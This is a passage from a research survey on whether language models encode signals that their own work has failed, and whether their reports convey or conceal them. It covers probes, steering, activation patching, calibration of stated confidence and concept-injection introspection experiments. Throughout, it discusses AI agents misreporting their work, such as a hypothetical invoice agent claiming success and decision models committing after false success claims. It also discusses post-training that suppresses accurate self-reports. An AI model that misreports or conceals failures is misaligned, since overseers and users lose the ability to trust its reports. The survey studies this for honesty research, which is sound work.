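These values show much weaker separation between right and wrong solutions than an AUROC of 0.95 does. Qwen2.5-3B, the model behind the 0.95, has a d of 0.55, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores of right and wrong solutions followed bell curves of equal width. The four values in the table would correspond to AUROCs between about 0.54 and 0.69. The conversion is approximate because probe scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but it suggests that much of the original performance came from differences between problems.

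In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B solve each problem twelve times and kept the solution that the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. At least one of the twelve solutions was right for 88% of the problems. The probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's choice did slightly worse than a random one. A probe that could rank attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have come much closer to 88%.

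### Trying to use the signal to fix mistakes

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve the models' mathematics, including choosing among twelve solutions and asking the model to revise its work. Asking for a revision every time lowered accuracy by three percentage points in both models they tested, while asking only when the solution was wrong raised it by one point.

The other two methods changed the activations. *Steering* pushes them along the direction that the probe uses:

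h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and h·ŵ measures the component of the activations h in that direction. Setting α to 1 removes this component, and setting it to 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. If the direction carried the error itself, removing the component should have improved the reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% at the strongest setting. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 60% to at most 64%.

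Finally, Yuan and colleagues tried activation patching, mixing activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal mix reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero and Qwen2.5-7B's from 33% to 7%. In the same test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But the 7B model's scores match 5, 1 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the sample may have been only 15 problems and the improvement only two more correct answers.

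Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. The steering results support the narrower claim that pushing on this direction does little to repair the model's reasoning. The patching results support less, because a patch that makes the output incoherent has broken the computation, so it reveals little about what the signal does in an intact model.

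Yuan and colleagues scored all four experiments by accuracy, so none tested whether the signal affects what the model says about its work. They didn't check, for example, whether strengthening the error direction would have lowered a confidence rating from 5 to 3. A signal that doesn't help the model correct a solution could still influence that rating. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model lacks access to the signal when it reports on its work, was trained to suppress it, or deliberately misreports.

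### Signals that precede the work

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.84 across three sets of mathematics problems. A word-based classifier applied to the question reached 0.64, and question length alone gave 0.61.

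A model's activations contain information about how hard a problem is for that model, beyond how hard it is in general. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes could recover both these scores and the model's own success rate, and the probe for the model's success rate predicted its failures better than the human scores did.

Longer reasoning made the signal harder to read. When GPT-OSS-20B went from its low to its high reasoning setting, the share of problems it solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used as a probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the activations probably still held much of the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

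A probe of this kind gives every attempt at the same prompt the same score, because the model's activations before the first output token are the same each time. That score is enough to decide which model should handle a question. On one set of mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to match the accuracy of the best model in their pool at about 70% lower cost. In the invoice example, though, such a probe would give the same warning whether the repair worked or failed.

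In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which answers questions about future events from news articles and states the probability that its answer is right. The researchers work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which developed the forecaster. On 3,020 forecasts, a probe of the model's internal activations and the model's stated probability were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC about 0.76 for both).

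The difference between the probe and the model was in calibration. The probe's *expected calibration error* was 0.044, and the model's was 0.093. This measure groups forecasts by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, giving larger groups more weight. Forecasts in which the model had about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% confidence were right 44% of the time.

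So this model's stated confidence separated likely failures from likely successes as well as the probe did, but the percentages were too high. A fixed conversion that turned 93% into 70% and 75% into 44% would correct much of this without using the activations. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues rescaled a model's stated confidence in this way. Its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe was better at ranking.

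On two other models, the probes ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.77 against 0.67 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.78 against 0.69 for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarfati and colleagues then removed forecasts in which the model had revealed its answer or probability while reasoning. The probe's advantage remained clear on GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.11, but on GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. At least one model's activations therefore contained information about its likely failures that its stated confidence didn't convey.

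That information may still be about the question rather than the forecast. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that detected only whether the articles contained a likely answer would therefore rank forecasts well. Consistent with this, probes on Eternis-Forecaster reached about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

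Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probe as a lie detector. They removed one article at a time from the prompt and compared how much the model's stated probability, its written reasoning and the probe's score each changed. In 460 cases the stated probability changed by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. The probe's score still changed in those 107 cases, 78.5% of the time in the same direction as the stated probability.

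"Lie detector" is a poor name for this because the model openly reported its new probability and left out only the reason for the change. The probe's score and the stated probability also tended to move together (a rank correlation of 0.57 across all the cases, including some with an added misleading article). This result is more relevant to honest reporting because it is the opposite of a gap between the signal and the report, although it doesn't show that one caused the other.

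### Comparing runs of the same task

In the worked case in Section 1, a predictor that knew only which of two tasks the agent was attempting scored 0.90 overall and 0.5 within each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula that shows where the 0.90 comes from:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

A_pooled is the ordinary AUROC. A_within is the AUROC for pairs of runs from the same task, and A_cross is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks. The weight w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same task. In the worked case, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so w is 0.18. A_within is 0.5 for those pairs. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so A_cross is about 0.99. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99, or 0.90.

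The share of pairs that come from the same task, w, shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In one set of 5,000 runs on 500 programming tasks, it was only about 0.07%. If a probe improved from chance to perfect at telling failed attempts from successful ones within each task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003. A pooled score from a set like this is therefore almost no evidence of whether a probe can detect that a particular attempt has failed.

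Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the within-task score directly, using runs that Silva and colleagues had collected from two models with ten attempts at each task. They replayed the runs, recorded activations after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, and trained linear probes to predict whether each run would fail. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, barely better than guessing. The best result that survived a correction for the number of tests was 0.551.

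The probes could identify the software project from these activations almost perfectly, and could estimate how long the run had become. A baseline that used only the run's length so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at all four points, but its within-task AUROC was also about 0.50. The method could detect a signal, since a test feature that encoded the outcome reached 1.00. For one of the two models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but they could have missed a weaker signal.

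These results are strong evidence against the idea that agents' activations contain an early warning that a particular run will fail. They are much weaker evidence about the final report, because the median run is 52 steps and the tenth turn usually comes long before the closing message. After only ten turns, an agent may not yet have made the mistake that makes the repair fail.

Information about the particular run seems to appear later. On these same tasks, predictors based on the agent's visible behavior were close to chance early on but reached a within-task AUROC of 0.656 when given the whole run. In a larger set of runs by other models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Weaker models' failures were also easier to predict. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and at or slightly below chance for the two strongest.

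A probe on the activations at the final message might therefore do better than 0.51 within a task. But the right comparison would be with the visible behavior, which already contains some of the information by then. If the invoice agent's log shows that it never tested an invoice spanning two months, a probe that detects trouble may be detecting something a careful reader of the log could also find.

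### From information to knowledge and concealment

Yuan and colleagues' comparison of repeated solutions provides modest evidence that, in most of the models they tested, the activations contain some information about the particular attempt. This counts against the view that every failure signal is a probe artefact, though task difficulty probably explains much of why the pooled scores are high.

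A model can encode information in its activations without knowing what it implies, because it may never have combined it. Suppose that the invoice agent's activations encode that the program handles dates, that the agent edited only two functions and that it ran few tests. The model might encode each of these facts to write the next line of code. A probe trained on thousands of labeled runs can learn that the combination usually means failure, give each fact a weight and add up the weights. The total of 0.85 behind the 70% estimate might then exist only in the probe, in which case the model wouldn't have concluded that it had probably failed.

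Subhnil and colleagues found that the same activations can support opposite conclusions. They compared wrong solutions that one bad step had made unrecoverable with wrong solutions the model could still have corrected at every point they checked. In the larger model, a probe trained on whether final answers were right rated the unrecoverable solution as more likely to be correct in 76% of pairs. That figure was only 40% for a probe trained partly on how often the model succeeded when it restarted from points along the way. The two probes also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. But if the probe's design can reverse the ranking, researchers can't treat either probe's score as the model's own estimate.

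To count as knowledge, the signal would also have to guide what the model does, as a belief must (Section 2). Concealment would further require the model to use the signal when writing its report and leave out what the signal indicates. Yuan and colleagues' concealment gap can't show this, because it compares a probe with a text classifier and doesn't involve the model's report.

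## Interventions that test whether the signal reaches the report

A model can't conceal a failure signal that never affects its report. Suppose researchers strengthened, weakened or deleted the signal in the invoice agent, and the agent wrote the same message every time. The agent then couldn't be choosing its words to hide this failure. Probes alone can't test whether the signal affects the report, and the interventions by Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy, not what the model said about its work.

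### Patching and steering

Activation patching usually starts with two runs that differ in one respect. In the invoice example, researchers could run the agent up to its final message twice, once with a log in which every test passes and once with a log in which one test fails. They would then:

1. Save the activations from both runs.
2. Repeat the first run, but at one layer and one token replace its activations with those from the second.
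3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record how likely the agent now is to write "Everything works".
4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

The result is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch reproduces:

share = (patched − first run) / (second run − first run)

If the probability of "Everything works" is 90% in the first run, 40% in the second and 60% after the patch, the patch has moved it 30 points, or 60% of the difference between the two runs. In that case, the activations at the patched point carry enough information about the failing test to change the message.

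Steering doesn't need matched runs. Yuan and colleagues took their direction from a probe, but researchers more often average the activations from runs in which the model was confident, subtract the average from runs in which it was doubtful, and add a multiple of the difference to a new run:

v = mean(h, confident runs) − mean(h, doubtful runs)

h′ = h + αv

If a positive α makes the reports more confident and a negative α makes them less so, the direction v can influence the report. But v contains every difference between the two groups of runs, which may include more than confidence. A negative result can also mislead, because removing a signal from one token may not change the report if another token carries a copy.

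### When the record outweighs the evidence

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies models in a position somewhat like the invoice agent's. These *decision models* read an agent's goal, the record of its actions and its latest observation, then give a probability to each option on a fixed list, such as "complete" or "click". Developers use them because they are faster and cheaper than a language model that writes out its choice. Problems arise when an action fails silently, such as when a tap misses the Wi-Fi switch but the record still lists the tap.

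The researchers built five versions of each of 1,235 situations. For the Wi-Fi task, they would look like this:

| Version | Tap in the record? | Claim of success in the record? | Wi-Fi on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | No | Off |
| Logged | Yes | No | Off |
| Logged + claim | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Done | Yes | No | On |
| Done + claim | Yes | Yes | On |

The situations came from Android phone screens, a text-based household game called ALFWorld and a simulated shop called WebShop. In each, one option commits the agent to the view that the step worked: declaring the task complete, moving on to the next step or buying the product.

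Comparing versions isolates the effect of each input on the log probability of committing. Going from Logged to Done changes only the observation. For the model decider-4b on phones, this raised the log probability by 0.05, multiplying the probability by about 1.05. Going from Honest to Logged raised the log probability by 1.10, tripling the probability, and adding the false claim raised it by another 0.80, more than doubling the probability. In all 12 combinations of four models and three settings, the logged action or the claim had a larger average effect than the observation. When a step had failed but was recorded as successful, the models committed in 53 to 100% of cases.

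These effect sizes probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a log probability can't rise above zero. In WebShop, the logged clicks alone raised decider-4b's log probability of buying by 3.71. That left little room for the observation (the page) to raise it further, so the observation's effect of 0.02 is hard to interpret.

AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared how well each model's own probability of committing and a linear probe on its activations separated successful steps from failed ones. The AUROCs below cover only situations whose record claims success, so the claim itself can't give away the answer:

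| Setting | Model | Wrong commitments | AUROC of the output | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | decider-4b | 95% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Phones | Kev-4B | 96% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Phones | decider-12b | 84% | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| ALFWorld | decider-4b | 90% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ALFWorld | Kev-4B | 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ALFWorld | decider-12b | 97% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | decider-4b | 100% | 0.54 | 1.00 |
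| WebShop | Kev-4B | 53% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | decider-12b | 99% | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The perfect probe scores in ALFWorld and WebShop are less impressive because a classifier that only counts words in the input also scores 1.00 in both. In ALFWorld a failed action produces the message "Nothing happens", and in WebShop the page shows the options unselected. The phone screens are a harder test. The word-counting classifier reached 0.59 on them, while the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80 across all five versions, though a better text classifier might close some of that gap.

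The probes also did poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion. A probe trained on artificial phone states reached only 0.63 on real screens. Another probe, trained on the constructed WebShop situations, blocked 95% of purchases when the researchers used it to veto a live agent's decisions. Each probe seems to have learned what failure looks like in its training data rather than a general state meaning "this step failed".

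To find out at which layers the record gains its influence, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues patched activations at the token where the model gives its answer. In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 16 had no effect. On phones, patching at layer 24 reproduced 60% of the screen's effect but only 25% of the claim's, which reached 62% at layer 30. In the larger decider-12b, the screen's effect also appeared before the claim's in all three settings.

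The researchers conclude that the record's influence becomes dominant in the last layers. However, each percentage is a share of that input's own effect, and the effects differ greatly in size. In decider-12b on phones, the screen's average effect was 0.21 and the logged action's was 1.10. At layer 32 of 48, patching reproduced 66% of the screen's effect (about 0.14) and 42% of the logged action's (about 0.46), so the record may already have had more influence in the middle layers. This estimate is rough because the patching experiment used only pairs of situations in which the probabilities clearly differed. By layer 42, patching reproduced 95% of the screen's effect, so the later layers had not erased the screen's influence.

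Deleting the record's tokens late in the computation, from layer 20 onward, didn't change how many wrong commitments decider-4b made, apparently because the record's influence had already spread to later tokens. Deleting the record from the input instead made the model reject 93% of correct completions on phones, because it needed the record to keep track of what the agent had done.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether the step had worked. The three models in the table had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successful and failed steps) of 60 to 62% on phones, 50 to 66% in WebShop, and 75 to 97% in ALFWorld. Guessing gives 50%. So on phones and in WebShop, a neutral question like those the MASK test relies on would usually not have revealed a belief that contradicted the decision.

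Fine-tuning decider-4b on labeled phone situations reduced wrong commitments after false claims from 91% to 47% on apps it had not seen. The screen's effect rose from 0.02 to 1.34, while the claim's effect fell from 0.74 to 0.08. The model could thus learn to use the evidence in the setting where it was trained, but in ALFWorld and WebShop it made as many wrong commitments as before.

Unlike the invoice agent, decision models choose from a list and write no report, and they judge records of another system's actions, so the failure isn't their own. The researchers also inserted most of the false claims themselves. As a check, they asked a language model to summarize 200 failed phone steps, showing it that the screen had not changed. It later judged that 78 of its own summaries claimed success. Three decision models then committed in 77 to 94% of cases after a false summary, compared with 26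 to 48% after an honest one. Kev-9B, a larger model, was a partial exception. The screen affected it more than either part of the record did, but it still committed after 65% of failed steps with a false claim.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

Verbalized confidence is closer to a report, because the model makes a statement about its own answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces such a statement. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a list of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", and the model then chose a level.

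The model might work out its confidence at the colon, when it has to state one. Or it might do so at the line break after the answer and retrieve the result later. The activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they can't reflect the request for a rating that follows. Four kinds of intervention pointed to the line break:

- *Steering* there raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the colon it worked best later, at layers 30 to 35.
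- *Patching* restored part of the original confidence. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level, and then put back only the original activations at the line break.
- *Swapping* activations at the line break between questions moved the rating towards that of the donor question. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect.
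- *Blocking attention*, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens, showed the route. In a shortened prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

Each block left most ratings unchanged, so the information probably travels by other routes too. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval from the line break as the main mechanism but not the only one.

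These results count against the most extreme version of missing access, in which a model's stated confidence depends only on what such statements usually look like. For short factual answers, stated confidence depends on something the model has computed about the answer, but that may not be a failure signal. The researchers built their steering direction by comparing answers rated "Almost certain" with answers rated "No chance", all of which were correct. The direction therefore captures the confidence the model will report. That confidence only partly tracks whether the answer is right, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

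Probes could also read confidence and correctness at the token just after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect. The token from which a probe predicts the invoice agent's failure could also be one where steering and patching would have no effect.

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It answered yes for 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the model lost almost all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability, so information stored there can influence what the model says about its own answers.

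A probe at the line break predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the analysis. But the probe was trained to predict the model's verdict, not whether the answer was right. When the model approved a wrong answer, the probe usually predicted approval too, so these results can't show that the model had detected an error and failed to report it.

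When Gemma changed a wrong answer, a probe weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.61), while the confidence Gemma had stated was close to chance (0.52).

### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

If an estimate of accuracy and the stated confidence are separate quantities inside a model, the first could be low while the second is high. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that this is how miscalibration arises. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it would state. Then they compared the probes' lists of weights, u and v, using their cosine similarity:

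cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't use this when it states its confidence.

Two probes can have orthogonal weights even when the signals they read are not independent. Suppose two entries in a model's activations both rise when a question is easy. One probe could read only the first entry, with weights (1, 0), and the other only the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between the weights would be zero, but the probes' scores would rise and fall together. To test for independence, researchers need to compare the scores or change one signal and see whether the other changes.

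A second method gave different results. Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only had to state its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26, a clear overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. So the relationship depends on both the method and the prompt. The negative value is more worrying for agents, because they usually report on their work in the same run in which they do it.

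Steering along the confidence direction changed the confidence that models stated. On mathematics problems, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Directions taken from pretrained models also worked on post-trained versions of those models. For Llama, strong negative steering reduced average stated confidence from 88% to 11%, so post-training had evidently not stopped this direction from affecting the report. But these results don't show whether the accuracy signal normally influences stated confidence. To test that, researchers would need to steer along the accuracy direction and see whether the stated confidence changes.

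Like the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues, the accuracy probe used activations from before the model began its answer, so it couldn't detect that a particular answer had failed. Miao and Ungar also built a system that steers the model's stated confidence to match the probe's estimate, and report that this improved calibration four- to sevenfold. That could help people who rely on the stated confidence, but the improved report gets its information from the probe, which the researchers trained on labeled answers.

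### Signals that guide action

A failure signal could also lead the invoice agent to run an extra test without changing its final message. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied a simpler action, declining to answer, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer in the first round, and asked it separately to state its confidence.

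Each measure helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other. The stated confidence was therefore missing some of what predicted abstention. This could happen even if both measures were noisy readings of a single signal. But random noise alone wouldn't explain why, in Gemma 3 27B, activations from just before the answer predicted each measure much better than the other measure did.

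The researchers then steered Gemma, which abstained on 28% of questions without steering. Pushing it towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59% to 54% between these extremes, so steering mainly changed whether the model answered.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the direction from questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and questions where the two probabilities were close, so part of it may be a tendency to choose the abstain option. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence, because their measure of confidence included the probability of abstaining.

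Gemma also showed no sign of using hidden information about whether its answer was right when deciding whether to abstain. A probe on its activations before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The part of this signal that the two confidence measures didn't explain predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51).

None of this shows a signal that guides a model's actions without influencing what it says, because abstaining is an answer that the user sees. A better test would measure how the same steering changes both a single model's actions and its stated confidence.

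### Outweighed, concealed or absent

A signal can influence a report and still be too weak to change it. Suppose that the passing tests add 3 to the total that determines whether the invoice agent writes an unqualified "Everything works", and the failure signal subtracts 1. The sigmoid function turns the total of 2 into a probability of 88%, compared with 95% without the failure signal. If the researchers deleted the test results from the log, the same signal would bring the total to −1 and the probability to 27%, so the agent would usually write something else.

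If the signal played no part in writing the report, changing it would not affect the report. If the agent were concealing the failure, the signal would help produce the misleading message, so strengthening it might, for example, lead the agent to stop mentioning invoices that span two months. An outweighed signal would push towards an accurate report, but too weakly to produce one.

The ALFWorld results fit the outweighed pattern well. Decider-4b's probability of moving on separated failed steps from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.96, so the evidence had reached its output. But the model moved on after 90% of the failed steps with a false claim, because the probability remained high enough. Across failed steps with and without a claim, applying a tuned threshold to the same probability reduced wrong commitments from 59% to 18%. In WebShop, the same model's AUROC was 0.54, so the evidence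 was nearly absent from its output, although a probe could read it perfectly.

Both patterns are closer to missing access than to deliberate misreporting, although in ALFWorld the access was weak rather than missing. Trained suppression could produce either pattern if training taught a model to rely on records. But at least part of decider-4b's tendency came before that training, since its pretrained base model already responded far more to a claim of success on phones (0.51) than to the screen (0.02). The experiments were not designed to detect deliberate misreporting, since the models had no user to mislead and nothing to gain from a wrong choice.

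The invoice agent's failure signal would be easier for the record to outweigh than the evidence in these experiments. The decision models saw a screen or message that contradicted the record, whereas the invoice agent had seen only passing tests, so nothing in its log contradicted the record.

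## Experiments on whether models can access their own states

The invoice agent might have had to report on its own internal state to warn the user about the repair. Researchers call such a report *introspection*. Under the minimal definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), a model's statement about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the statement.

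Comșa and Shanahan give two examples from Google's Gemini. When they asked it to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it listed six steps, the last of which included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't do that, and human writers' accounts in its training data are enough to explain the answer. They also asked Gemini whether its *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini noted that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly answered "relatively low". Comșa and Shanahan count this second case as introspection because the temperature affected the responses, which in turn affected the answer.

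But anyone who read the same responses could have drawn the same conclusion. The invoice agent could likewise reread its log, notice that it never tested an invoice spanning two months, and warn the user. That warning would be honest and useful, but it wouldn't show that the agent had access to the failure signal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore also requires *internality*, which means that the state must influence the model's description of it internally, not through text the model has already written.

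A model that meets this requirement has *privileged access* to its state, though only compared with people who don't have a copy of the model (Section 3). To account for this, Siyuan Song and colleagues propose that the model's report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses their proposal.

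### Planting a known state

Researchers can't easily check a report about an internal state if they don't know what the state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, got around this by putting a known state into the model. The method is called *concept injection*. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread." Save its activations at one layer, just before it replies, and subtract the average activations for other words. The difference, v, represents bread.
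2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, add a multiple of v to the activations, from just before the trial begins until the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another language model classify the replies.

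This is ordinary steering, except that the researchers test whether the model reports being steered. The prompt is identical on both kinds of trial, so the model can't use it to tell them apart.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected concept before naming it, and then named it correctly. A model that named the concept first could have detected the injection by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the nine Claude models he tested, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the nine claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials.

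In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had changed the wording of the reply even though the model denied detecting it. Detection also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

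Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an agent judging its own past work. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of the conversation. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected a vector representing that word into the activations preceding the word, the model said it had intended it. So the model judged its earlier output partly by its activations from before that output. Such a judgment can be wrong, since here the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

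### Noticing without naming

At least five groups took up Lindsey's question within months, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). In the largest of the replications described here, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two open models. The ranges in this table run from the least to the most sensitive injection layer:

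| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it detected an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates leave out incoherent replies and can't be compared with Lindsey's 20%, which also required the model to name the concept correctly. There were few control trials, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

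Qwen's wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. When it guessed "apple", it seems to have fallen back on a default, since it gives that word a probability of 97% when asked simply to "Name a word". Its other wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

In two further experiments with Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald examined noticing an injection separately from naming the injected concept. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model detected it about as often as before, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Right names also came later in the replies than wrong ones, after about 15 to 43 words instead of about 12. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guesses, often correctly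 because the continuing injection pushes its words towards the concept.

The detection rate includes some general readiness to say yes. At many layers, Qwen, after an injection, was as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald so concentrated on layers where the two rates differed clearly. At one of these layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported its own injection, so some of the detection was specific to the model's own state.

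### How detection works in one model

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection through Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Kumaran and colleagues studied stated confidence. They used an interpretability tool that breaks a layer's computation into many *features*, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Two groups of features mattered:

- *Gate features* push the model towards answering "No". They are active when nothing unusual has happened.
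- *Evidence carriers* respond to disturbances in the activations and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes only a little.

An injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When Macar and colleagues reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore help cause the report, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the features that control them.

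The ability to tell injected from uninjected runs appeared during post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B have released a copy from each stage of its training. Training that model to imitate good responses didn't produce the ability, which appeared after *direct preference optimization*, where a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The subject of the pairs mattered little, but the benefit almost disappeared when Macar and colleagues shuffled which response was preferred. Training that isn't about a model's own state can therefore give it some access to that state.

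Post-training also seems to suppress these reports. Chat models learn to refuse certain requests and to deny having thoughts. Researchers can remove much of the refusal behavior by deleting one direction from the activations. At a weak injection strength, deleting that direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

Experiments on other models support the same conclusion. The *logit lens* applies a model's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to an earlier layer. Lederman and Mahowald used it on trials in which Qwen and Llama denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control runs, but it fell again near the final layers. Injection lowered this relative probability on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency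 to say yes doesn't explain the rise. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how introspection might work, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

These results are a good model of trained suppression, because the activations contain a signal, the model's report contradicts it, and researchers can recover an accurate report without giving the model new information about the particular trial. But the signal is about an injection, so the results don't show that a coding agent's failure signal is suppressed in the same way.

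### Agreement, anomalies and shortcuts

Singh and colleagues argue that detecting injections doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, a model would need to represent something about its own representations, as in "my answer was produced by guessing". A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would detect many injections without doing this.

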